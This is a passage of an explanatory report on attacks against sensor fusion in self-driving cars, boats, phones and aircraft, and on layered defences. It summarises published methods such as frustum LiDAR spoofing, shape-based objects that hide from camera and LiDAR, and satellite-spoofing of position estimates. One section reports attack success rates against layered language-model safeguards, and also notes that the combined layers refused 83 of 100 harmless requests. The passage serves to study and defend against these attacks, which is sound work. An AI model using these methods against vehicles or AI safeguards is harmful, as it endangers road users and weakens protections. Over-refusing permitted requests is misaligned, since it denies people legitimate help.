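The theorem assumes an exact linear model and readings without noise, so a real vehicle would need to allow some tolerance, and an attacker could hide small errors within it. Finding the false sensors can also take too long, because the most reliable method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. A faster approximation exists, but it may handle fewer false sensors.

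### Two detectors and one decision

An object detector decides whether something is there, so its errors are phantom objects and missed objects instead of wrong distances. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, each with its own detector, and an attacker can deceive each detector 10% of the time, independently of the other.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of fooling each of a car's two sensors, independently of the other. If the car accepts an object that either sensor detects, a phantom gets through when at least one sensor is fooled, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. A real object disappears only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.1² = 1% of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, a phantom gets through 1% of the time and a real object disappears 19% of the time.

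| Rule for accepting an object | Phantoms accepted | Real objects hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 19% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 1% | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness brings both error rates below 10%, because one fooled sensor can no longer determine the result.

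All of these figures depend on independence. If a single object deceives the camera and the radar together, every attack that works on one works on both, and the 1% becomes 10%. The 19% also becomes 10%, so the choice of rule no longer matters and the second sensor adds nothing. In general, if d is the chance of deceiving each sensor and ρ is the correlation between the two successes, then

chance of deceiving both = d² + ρd(1 − d).

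With d = 10%, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the chance, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Engineers can't reliably measure this correlation by watching sensors fail in normal use, because ordinary failures can have separate causes, while an attacker will look for a cause that affects both sensors. For example, a camera may lose an object in low sun, and a radar may lose it behind a lorry.

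### Whether several sensors are harder to fool than one

The claim that several sensors are harder to fool than one depends on four premises. The first is that the attacker must deceive more than one sensor, and the table shows that this premise can fail. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, an attacker who wants it to brake needs to deceive only one, and an extra sensor gives that attacker another target.

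The second premise is that each extra sensor makes an attack harder to carry out. This is often true. For example, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road doesn't affect a radar. But the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against fused sensors.

The third premise is independence, meaning that an attack's success against one sensor doesn't make success against another more likely. Different hardware alone doesn't establish this.

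Sensors can share a weakness if their detection models learned from the same data. Two cameras with the same detection model will probably misread the same sticker, even if different companies made the lenses. A camera model and a LiDAR model are less alike, because a pattern of colours has no direct equivalent in a cloud of points. But if engineers trained both on the same recorded drives, and those drives included no overturned lorries, both models may miss one.

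Calibration is another shared weakness. To compare a camera with a LiDAR, the software needs the angle between them and the exact time of each measurement. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. The software can tolerate such errors by accepting looser matches, but this can also let false readings pass. An attack on one sensor can also spread to another that relies on its data. Many vehicles use satellite navigation to correct LiDAR scans for the car's own movement, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which false satellite signals distort the LiDAR's point cloud without the attacker using a laser.

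A single physical object can also affect every sensor at once. Zhang and colleagues cite an object designed to evade both the camera and LiDAR detectors. In a simpler case, a camera and a LiDAR will both correctly measure the car-shaped surface of an inflatable car. Their agreement is evidence that something is there, but not that it is a car, because both measure its shape and neither measures its material. A radar might help if the inflatable returned a weak echo, but an attacker could cover the inflatable in metal foil.

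Designers can make independence more plausible by choosing sensors that fail for different physical reasons. Some drones carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one should not affect the others. An attacker could still play several sounds at once, so this design makes an attack harder but not impossible.

The last premise is that the software will detect when false readings are inconsistent with each other. A camera and a radar could each report a false pedestrian, one on the left of the road and the other on the right. If the software checks only that both have detected a pedestrian, it will treat this as agreement.

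### Combining several biometrics

A system that confirms a person's identity from both face and fingerprint uses late fusion. Rodrigues and colleagues found in 2009 that an impostor can often defeat a system that combines several traits by spoofing only one of them.

The weakness can come from adding scores. Suppose a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher each give a score from 0 to 1, and the system accepts anyone whose scores add up to at least 1. A genuine customer might score 0.8 on each, while an ordinary impostor might score 0.2 on each and fall well short. An impostor with a good copy of the customer's fingerprint might score 0.95 on the fingerprint and 0.2 on the face. The total is 1.15, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face doesn't match.

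Designers add scores because this works well on honest users and ordinary impostors. A customer with a cut finger can still get in with a good face match. The same tolerance lets a strong counterfeit of one trait make up for a poor match on another. Face and fingerprint matchers have changed completely since 2009, but better matchers don't remove this problem if a high score can still make up for a low one.

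Requiring both traits to pass separately would stop this impostor, but it would also reject more genuine customers. If each test independently rejects 3% of them, the two together reject almost 6%. A compromise is to give less weight to traits that are easier to fake, but the designer has to predict which those will be. Voice copying has become much easier in recent years, so weights chosen earlier could now favour the attacker. A phone that accepts either a face or a fingerprint offers the least protection, since an impostor can choose whichever is easier to copy.

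### Consistency across sensors and over time

A consistency check needs a relation that holds in every genuine scene and would be hard for an attacker to preserve. Some relations are geometric. A solid car blocks a LiDAR's view of the road behind it, so a scan that shows both a car and the road directly behind it is suspicious. A camera and a LiDAR should also place the same object in the same direction. Other checks use an object's surroundings. For example, a stop sign rarely stands in the middle of a motorway, although one is occasionally placed there during roadworks.

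Checks over time rely on objects moving smoothly. If a car ahead is 30, 29 and 28 metres away in three readings a tenth of a second apart, it should be about 27 metres away in the next. A reading of 18 metres would mean the gap had shrunk by 10 metres in a tenth of a second, a closing speed of 360 km/h. The software can reject that reading without a second sensor.

An attacker can get past this check by changing the false position slowly. Suppose the software predicts a vehicle's position from its previous estimate and accepts a difference of up to half a metre each second. False satellite signals that shift the position by 40 centimetres a second would pass every time, because each new prediction starts from an estimate that is already wrong. After nine seconds the error would be 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. To detect this drift, the software has to compare the position with a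 source that the false signals do not affect, such as lane markings in the camera picture.

Physics can supply a more exact relation. Tharayil and colleagues used one to protect phones, in which a gyroscope measures rotation and a magnetometer measures the surrounding magnetic field. When someone turns a phone in a steady field, the field appears to turn the opposite way from the phone's point of view. If ω is the rotation that the gyroscope reports and B is the field that the magnetometer reports, then

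dB/dt = −ω × B.

The left side is how quickly the measured field changes, and × is the vector cross product. If a phone turns at 0.5 radians per second at right angles to a field of 50 microtesla, the magnetometer reading should change by 25 microtesla per second. If an attacker uses sound to make the gyroscope report this rotation while the phone lies still, the magnetometer reading stays constant, and the mismatch reveals the attack. Replaying an old gyroscope recording should fail for the same reason.

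The software averages the squared difference between the two sides over short periods and raises an alarm if most of the averages are too high. In live tests with sound and magnets, it was 97% to 99% accurate on two phones and 95.7% accurate on a small sensor board. On recorded data from an iPhone SE, accuracy was only 74.4%. The phones are now about ten years old. Accuracy also doesn't show how often the software raises false alarms. If errors were evenly divided between attacks and normal use, 98% accuracy would mean that 2% of normal readings caused an alarm, or 72 false alarms an hour on a phone that checked once a second.

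The equation also can't check rotation around the direction of the magnetic field, because such rotation doesn't change the measured field and the right side is zero. An attacker who fully controlled the gyroscope and knew the phone's orientation could therefore report a false rotation around that axis without causing a mismatch. A passing lorry or a steel door causes a mismatch even when the phone has not turned, because it changes the field.

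Tharayil and colleagues also tested whether the two sensors were independent. The magnetometer ignored sound, as they expected, but the gyroscope reacted slightly to a magnetic field. The reaction was strongest at about 27 kHz, the frequency at which sound also disturbed it. They suspect that the field made a metal cover inside the phone vibrate. They could only add noise to the gyroscope's readings this way, not control them. However, a magnetic field that could control both sensors precisely would defeat the check.

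With only two sensors there is no majority, so a mismatch shows that at least one is false but not which one. Tharayil and colleagues suggest also testing each sensor's readings for distortion, which could identify a gyroscope disturbed by sound. Replayed readings would pass that test, so the software could detect the attack from the mismatch but not tell which sensor to ignore.

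## Experiments on attacks against fused sensors

Researchers have recommended sensor fusion as a defence against deception far more often than they have tested it. In the tests so far, fusion has stopped some attacks designed for a single sensor, but attackers who planned for fusion have usually defeated it, mostly on recorded or simulated data.

### RAND's case for fusion

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from American military sensors. They imagined a defender with three sources of data: aerial photographs, intercepted radio conversations, and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path. The researchers attacked each source separately.

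To test the photographs, the researchers put printed adversarial patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors. When they added patches digitally to stored images, detection fell almost to zero for all three. The printed patches worked only below about 100 feet, where they could make one Jeep look like two objects. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work from the distances at which military aircraft operate.

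The detectors were not ideal for this test. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on images of towns, not deserts, and one often labelled the unpatched Jeep a building. The test is still a rare direct comparison of the same kind of attack in digital images and outdoors.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video would defeat a patch that worked 99% of the time. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds. But this assumes that errors in different frames are independent. The same patch appears in every frame, so if it fools the detector in one, it will probably do so in the next.

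A separate test measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. It used a simple classifier that sorted very small photographs into ten kinds of object and was 73% accurate on unaltered pictures. The attackers changed the pixels directly, and those without full knowledge of the model first trained a substitute.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
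| The training data and the model's architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker removed most of the classifier's usefulness. Secrecy gave little protection here, although a larger model with less predictable training data might be harder to imitate.

Results for the other two sources, radar images and intercepted speech, were mixed. In simulated radar images, bright reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's average precision, which falls when it misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or misplaces its boxes, from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored average precision to 56%. In the intercepted speech, the accuracy of speaker recognition software fell from 82% to 70% under an adversarial attack, but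 to 32% when the researchers lowered the quality of the recording. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the attack was designed to disrupt transcription, not speaker recognition.

RAND bases its argument for fusion on these separate tests. A printed patch does not affect a radar image or a radio conversation, so the attacker needs a different method for each source, and all the methods have to work at once. This is plausible, but the researchers never attacked a system that combined the three sources.

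RAND also describes a case in which several sensors failed without any attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a LiDAR, and by RAND's account two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. RAND therefore recommends that fusion software keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

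### A defence tested with data from the sea

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested a fused system in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*. They used recordings from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth, which had a camera, a radar and a receiver for AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, size and position. AIS messages are easy to counterfeit because they carry no proof of who sent them.

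Each source has its own detector, which gives every contact (a possible ship or other object) a confidence score c between 0 and 1. The system then makes three checks:

1. Do the other sources report a matching contact?
2. Is the contact in the same place in each source?
3. Does the size in the AIS message fit the size of the radar echo?

A contact that passes check k gains a fixed amount δₖ, and one that fails loses the same amount. If sₖ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, then

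final score = min(max(c + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, 0), 1).

If each failed check lowers the score by 0.3, a false ship that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks would score −0.2, which the system raises to 0. The system shows the operator this score and does not delete the contact.

The researchers report reductions in loss of "up to" 35% for altered images, 100% for adversarial patches and 100% for spoofing. Loss here is the average squared difference between the score and the correct answer, which is 0 for a false contact. The conditions matter a great deal:

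| Attack | Loss without the checks | Loss with the checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered radar and AIS displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The perfect result for patches came from attacks that targeted only the camera's detector. No radar or AIS data matched the false object, so its score fell to zero. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduced the loss only to 0.199. Against altered displays, compressing the image worked better than fusion and cut the loss to 0.195.

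The spoofing results may explain why fusion sometimes helped so much less. When there are several false contacts, a false AIS message may happen to lie close to a false radar echo, and each then makes the other look genuine, which cannot happen with a single false contact. The jump in loss from one contact to three therefore seems more important than the improvement from three to five, which Walter and colleagues emphasise. An attacker would choose positions that match instead of leaving this to chance.

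Penalising unconfirmed contacts can also lower the scores of real vessels. A kayak, for example, has no AIS transmitter and returns a weak radar echo, so it could be penalised like a false ship unless the software is designed not to require confirmation for it. In 300 scenes without an attack, the checks reduced the average loss from 0.171 to 0.121, but the size of the errors varied more. This would be consistent with confidence falling for some real contacts and rising for most.

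The boat and its sensor data were real, but the researchers inserted the measured attacks into stored images. They also designed the attacks to fool the individual detectors, not the checks, so the results don't show how the system would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### One object against several sensors

An attacker who knows that a car compares its camera with its LiDAR can look for something that affects both. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used an object's shape. Changing the shape moves the points the LiDAR measures and alters the outline and shading in the camera image, whereas a coloured pattern mostly affects the camera. They computed shapes for everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, so that a person would still recognise the object but a fused detector would miss it.

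The attack, which computes object shapes that camera and LiDAR detectors miss, succeeded more than 90% of the time on real driving data against fusion software, including the version in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The researchers also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR, and the detectors missed it. In a driving simulator, the car hit the object in every run. The researchers did not test the collisions on a road, and they needed full knowledge of the detection models to compute the shapes.

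Cao and colleagues searched for one shape that fooled both detectors, so the two failures were not independent. Adding a radar should make such a search harder. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes an attack on a camera, a LiDAR and a radar with a single type of object. In experiments with a real test vehicle, two of these small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the fused system. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the signals passed through real air and sensors. But the experiments used one test vehicle and an attacker who knew its models, so they can't show how often the attack would work on other cars.

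### Points in front of or behind a real car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the clearest evidence that fusion stops simple attacks. False LiDAR points that were known to fool LiDAR-only detectors did not fool detectors that also used a camera, because the camera images showed no car where the points had been added.

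They then designed an attack that keeps the two sensors in agreement. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a box around a car in the picture corresponds to a long volume of space that widens with distance, called a frustum. Without deceiving the camera, an attacker can place false LiDAR points inside the frustum, in front of or behind the real car. These points match the camera's detection of a car in that direction but give the wrong distance.

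All eight perception algorithms in the study, some LiDAR-only and some fused, were vulnerable to this frustum attack. Existing tests for LiDAR spoofing also failed to detect it. By moving the spoofed points smoothly from one scan to the next, the researchers could mislead the software that tracks vehicles over time and make the car respond dangerously.

A stricter consistency check might compare the car's apparent size with its reported distance. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres away and false points put it at 40 metres, its width in the picture would imply a real width of 3.6 metres, which is too wide for a car. But if the false points put it at 22 metres, the implied width would be 1.98 metres, which is normal. The check would therefore miss small shifts, and a series of them might be enough to suggest that the car ahead is braking or pulling away.

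### Attacks through the camera alone

The frustum attack left the camera's data intact, whereas Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attacked only the camera in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. They tested six models that combine camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network. All six were vulnerable, even though the LiDAR still measured the scene correctly. A patch on a chosen object could lower its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, and a patch elsewhere in the scene could lower a model's average precision from 0.824 to 0.353.

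These fusion models learned how much weight to give each sensor from ordinary driving data, in which the camera input is rarely manipulated. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a fusion model is only as robust to attack as its most vulnerable sensor.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar problem in systems that combine a camera with a radar. They tested five published algorithms on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Two detect objects and three estimate the distance to every part of the scene. The researchers damaged one sensor's data at a time and left the other's unchanged.

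The experiments simulated eight kinds of damage to the camera picture, such as motion blur and distortion from an extra lens. For the radar, they gave points false distances, removed points or added false ones. The table shows the largest change in each group compared with undamaged data from the same set of tests.

| Task | Worst camera damage | Worst radar damage |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (two algorithms) | Average precision about 26% lower for both | Average precision 4% and 8% lower |
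| Estimating distance (three algorithms) | Average error 177% to 430% higher | Average error 13% to 21% higher |

Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the average precision of the two object detectors by less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these algorithms rely mainly on the camera, because its images are much denser than the radar data. The algorithms typically use the camera to propose object locations, then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals.

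This makes false radar points fairly harmless, but it also limits the radar's ability to correct the camera's errors. If the camera misses a pedestrian, such software may discard the radar echo that could have revealed the mistake. The algorithms therefore resist radar attacks partly because they make little use of the radar.

The study can't establish that radar attacks are generally harmless. It spread the damage across the scene and measured average performance, so a single false car directly ahead might barely change the average but still make the vehicle brake. There is also no common scale for comparing a blurred picture with a missing radar point. The camera results are more worrying because none of the attacks was optimised against the algorithms, and an optimised attack would probably do more harm than blur.

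### Two counterfeits that agree

An attacker could also fake the same object in two sensors separately. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) considered an attacker who projects an infrared image for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR. The attacker must estimate the position and angle of one sensor relative to the other so that the false points line up with the false image. Both signals must also arrive within the same cycle of the fusion software, which is about a tenth of a second for a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second.

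The researchers inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians, with matching LiDAR points, into 400 recorded scenes from the KITTI driving data rather than building this equipment. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a score above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. The successful phantoms scored an average of 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, so many of the false pedestrians only just passed the threshold.

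The researchers had copied these objects from real scenes, so it is not surprising that the detector accepted them. A detector that rejected them would probably reject many real cars and pedestrians too. The 85.5% therefore reflects how often the detector recognises realistic data more than how often a roadside attacker could succeed.

The experiment also lacks the comparison needed to show that fusion was the weak point. Khan and Hasan used a pipeline built on PointPillars, a detector originally designed for LiDAR data alone, and do not report how often it accepted the false points without the matching picture. If the LiDAR points alone succeeded about as often, the camera was contributing little and the attacker did not need to coordinate the two inputs. A third test, with the picture and the points deliberately misaligned, would show whether the system checked that they agreed.

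By definition, perfect counterfeits in every sensor would pass any consistency check. It is not yet known how close an attacker can get to this in the physical world.

### Taking over a position estimate

Self-driving cars also use fusion to estimate their position, typically by combining satellite navigation with motion sensors and a position calculated by matching LiDAR scans to a map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether this combination could withstand false satellite signals, using an attack they call FusionRipper.

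The attack exploits the way that fusion software weights its sources by their apparent precision. For two independent estimates with error variances σ_s² (satellite) and σ_l² (LiDAR), the best weight for the satellite position is

w = (1/σ_s²) / (1/σ_s² + 1/σ_l²).

If the typical errors are 20 cm for the satellite position and 5 cm for the LiDAR position, the satellite position gets a weight of about 6%. A false shift of one metre in the satellite position then moves the combined estimate by only 6 cm. But on a stretch of road with few landmarks, the software may estimate the LiDAR error at 40 cm. The satellite position's weight then rises to 80%, and the same false shift moves the combined estimate by 80 cm.

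Real software repeats this calculation many times a second and starts each time from its previous estimate. Shen and colleagues found that false satellite data could sometimes pull the estimate so far that the correct LiDAR position looked like an error. The software then rejected the LiDAR, and the attacker gained control of the estimate. Their attack, FusionRipper, waits until the system is vulnerable in this way and then increases the false shift.

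Researchers tested a satellite-signal spoofing attack on positioning software from a production-grade system, using six recordings of real drives. With the best settings for each recording, the attack pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. When the researchers had to choose the settings in advance, the average success rates were above 80%. They simulated the false signals and did not take over a moving car.

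FusionRipper succeeds with only one false source out of several. The majority bound from the previous section doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to methods designed to tolerate false sensors.

### From recorded data to the road

Most of these results come from recorded data, and the differences in realism are large enough to affect what they prove:

| Study | Setting of the main result | How the attack reached the system |
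|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | Outdoor test, single sensor | Printed patches filmed from a drone |
| Walter and colleagues | Recordings made at sea | Alterations to stored images |
| Cao and colleagues (2021) | Recorded drives, a printed object and simulated collisions | Computed shapes, some of them scanned by real sensors |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Recorded drives and simulation | False points added to LiDAR scans |
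| Cheng and colleagues | Recorded drives | Patches added to camera pictures |
| Zhu and colleagues | Real test vehicle | Physical objects in front of the sensors |
| Shen and colleagues | Recorded drives | Simulated satellite signals |
| Khan and Hasan | Recorded drives | Pictures and points added to the data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Recorded drives | Simulated damage to one sensor's data |

Recorded data let researchers repeat an attack thousands of times and compare many algorithms under the same conditions. They are good evidence of how software responds once false data have reached it, but much weaker evidence of whether an attacker can get those data into the sensors of a moving car. Digital and physical results can differ greatly, as with RAND's patches, which worked almost perfectly in digital files and not at all from above 100 feet.

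The gap should be wider for attacks that need two signals at once. If two false signals each reached their sensor correctly in 70% of frames and failed independently, both would arrive in only 49% of frames. Vibration, sunlight and the difficulty of aiming at a moving car could reduce this further. An attack that uses one physical object needs no such coordination, which may be why Zhu and colleagues could demonstrate theirs on a real vehicle.

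A bench test with a real sensor and a printed object shows that the sensor registers the false shape, but the sensor may be stationary, close to the object and in good light. A road test adds motion and changing distance, but researchers can safely make only a few runs. No single setting is both realistic and able to provide enough trials to measure a low miss rate.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 41 altered the input to a sensor, while only six attacked the fusion stage. Most attacks took place in simulators or on recorded data. Few studies tested attacks in varied weather, and few followed an attack for long enough to show whether the vehicle would recover.

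Of the 48 papers in the review, 16 recommended fusion or something similar as a defence, often after demonstrating an attack on a single sensor, and many gave no evidence that it would stop that attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan call for tests on closed tracks, or with real sensors connected to simulated vehicles. They also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing. Two of the three wrote *Cross-Modal Phantom*, which describes the same kind of attack, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. Li and colleagues also list fragile fusion as an overlooked problem in their survey of more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and vehicles.

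The experiments are also limited by the age of the software they tested. The attacks published between 2020 and 2024 are out of date as tests of particular products, and the 2026 studies did not test current ones. PointPillars dates from 2019, and Zhou and colleagues could test only algorithms with public code. Newer commercial systems may weight sensors better or have additional checks that outsiders don't know about. The experiments show that fusion doesn't protect a system automatically, but not how vulnerable a car on sale today is.

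### False satellite positions in aircraft

Many airliners and business jets combine satellite navigation with an inertial system, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation. The inertial system needs no outside signal, so nobody can spoof it by radio, but its position error grows by roughly one nautical mile an hour. Satellite positions keep this error small.

Combining satellite and inertial positions can allow false satellite data to affect the inertial position. The software compares the two positions and uses the difference to estimate the inertial system's errors. If a false satellite position drifts away at one metre per second, the software may estimate that the inertial system has a velocity error of that size and start to correct for it. If this correction remains after the false signal stops, it would move the calculated position by 3.6 km in an hour.

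OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, began collecting reports of such cases in 2023. One crew north of Baghdad reported that their inertial system showed a drift of 70 to 90 miles and that their other navigation failed too, so they needed headings from air traffic controllers all the way to Doha. In its *GPS Spoofing* report of September 2024, OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January and about 1,500 a day in August.

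Some aircraft are more exposed than others. Some inertial systems keep a separate position that satellite data don't affect, so the crew can return to it. Others supply only a position that combines inertial and satellite data, and crews often can't restart the inertial system properly until the aircraft is stationary on the ground. False positions can also trigger ground-proximity warnings at cruising altitude, and crews who have seen many false warnings may respond too slowly to a real one.

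The International Air Transport Association and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported in June 2025 that losses of satellite signal rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. That figure counts lost signals, usually caused by jamming, so it doesn't measure how often false positions contaminated an inertial system.

These cases do not involve AI perception, because the navigation software combines measurements with fixed equations and uses no trained detector. They are relevant because the fusion has the same weakness that FusionRipper exploits, in which a trusted but false source corrupts the estimate used to judge the others. Most of the affected aircraft were probably not targets. Armed forces in conflict zones broadcast false signals mainly to misdirect drones and missiles, and these signals also corrupted airliners' navigation, although they were not designed to defeat it.

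## Combining the defences and responding to an alarm

Every defence described so far leaves some attacks undetected, so engineers usually recommend using several at once. This helps when one defence catches what another misses. The table shows what each defence can detect at the four points where an attacker can interfere, and the conditions it needs to work.

| Where the deception enters | Watermark or signature | Distortion detection | Sensor fusion |
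|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Nothing, because the sensor's data are authentic | Patches and other computed patterns, if they leave a trace that the attacker hasn't removed | Objects that seem real to only one kind of sensor, if another sensor measures a property that gives them away |
| The signal on its way to the sensor | Counterfeits of a signal that contains a secret, if the attacker can't learn the secret in time or relay the genuine signal | Overlap between true and false signals, if the true signal still arrives | False readings from a minority of sensors, if the sensors measure comparable things |
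| The data on their way to the detector | Almost any change, if the key is secret and the device signs only its own measurements | Clumsy changes, but not a replay of genuine data | Changes to one sensor's data, if the attacker can't reach the others |
| The creation of a media file | Output from generators that add a mark, if nobody has removed or forged it | Traces of generation, if the generator resembles those in the training data | Very little, unless someone else recorded the same event |

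The best combination of defences depends on where an attack is likely to enter. An intruder in a car's internal network may be able to change the camera, LiDAR and radar data together, so comparing them adds little and authentication adds a great deal. Comparing the sensors is much more useful against a roadside projector, where authentication adds little.

### A patch on a stop sign

Suppose someone puts an adversarial patch on a stop sign, causing a car's detector to classify it as a speed limit sign. The camera's signature is valid because nobody has altered the data. A distortion test may flag the patch's dense pattern, especially if the attacker didn't know about the test. The LiDAR correctly measures a flat plate on a pole, but it doesn't identify the sign's wording, so it can't reveal the camera's wrong label. If the software treats the LiDAR's detection as confirmation, it may assign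 the wrong label a higher confidence.

If the distortion test misses 40% of such patches and the other two defences miss all of them, the three layers together miss 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 40%, so they protect the car from these patches no better than the distortion test alone. It would be more useful to add a source of information about what the sign should say, such as a map that lists stop signs. The map would have to be up to date, and it wouldn't help with temporary signs at roadworks.

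### When layers fail together

Suppose that two tests miss 20% and 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. In general, if m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If the two tests' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that an attack evades both is 15%, compared with 6% if the misses were independent. The second test still catches 70% of all attacks, but only 24% of those that get past the first.

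Correlation between the tests' errors, however, lowers the combined false-alarm rate. If either test can raise an alarm, and they wrongly flag 2% and 3% of genuine inputs, together they flag 4.9% if their errors are independent, but only 3% if the second test also flags everything the first does. Independent misses and overlapping false alarms would be ideal, but adding a test that responds to different features tends to make both kinds of error more independent.

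An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that pass both tests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* tested such an attack on a combination of three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed separately. The combination raised an alarm if any of the three did. On small colour pictures, an attacker who knew about all three detectors needed an average change of 0.18 units, compared with 0.11 when there was no detector, and the changes were still invisible.

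The detectors shared weaknesses. Images designed to fool only the detector that read the classifier's inner layers also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Ensembles whose parts were meant to complement each other did little better. On handwritten digits, combining two kinds of feature squeezing forced the attacker to make changes 23% larger than the stronger kind did alone.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues more optimistically that many weak defences can complement each other if they are varied enough. It trains each classifier on pictures altered in a different way and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. But even when designers build the defences differently, an attacker might still find one change that fools most of them.

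Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how layers fail together. They studied safeguards that stop a language model from answering harmful requests, so their figures don't apply to cameras or watermarks, but engineers could test those defences the same way. Without safeguards, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The best of six layers reduced this to 64.7% on its own. Based on tests of each layer alone, the researchers would have expected an attack to get past all six 47.3% of the time, but the rate against the combined system was 57.3%.

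A seventh layer, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, cut the attack's success rate to 3% by itself, and all seven layers together cut it to 2%. The seventh layer was therefore far more effective than the six weaker ones, though it let 19% of attempts through under a different attack. The language model was old and easy to mislead. On a model that refused more readily, testing the six layers one at a time again underestimated the attack's success rate, predicting 1.3% when the true figure was 6.3%.

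Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguards. Two such runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the safeguards' apparent shared weakness came from some requests being easier targets than others. Engineers who find that a camera and a LiDAR miss the same pedestrians should likewise check whether those pedestrians were far away.

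The seven layers together also raised more false alarms than the researchers expected from the separate tests. They refused 83 of 100 harmless requests instead of the expected 60, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Some layers change the request or the model's instructions, which affects the layers that follow. A car could have a similar problem if it smoothed each camera frame before checking a fragile watermark, because the smoothing would break the mark and cause an alarm every time.

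### Watermarks that confuse detectors

A watermark changes the picture or recording that a detector later examines. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, tested how two watermarks affected nine detectors of fake faces. On average, the detectors recognised 43.1% of the fakes before watermarking, 38.0% with one watermark and 37.5% with the other. Ordinary JPEG compression lowered the figure more, to about 22%. The detectors missed most fakes even without a watermark, and the fakes came from generators that are now several years old, so the five-point drop is a poor guide to current systems.

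Wu and colleagues developed AdvMark to reverse the effect. It trains a watermark to push detectors towards the correct answer, which in effect makes the watermark a helpful adversarial example. They trained one version using three of the nine detectors. On the other six, the average share of fakes recognised rose from 44% without a watermark to 70% with it. Many versions reduced image quality somewhat. An attacker could presumably also train a watermark to push detectors towards the wrong answer.

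Watermarks can also interfere with the training of detectors. Many speech generators watermark their output, but genuine recordings usually have no watermark, so a detector trained on both may learn to detect the watermark instead of the traces of generation. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors on the same speech, except that one detector's fake examples all carried a watermark.

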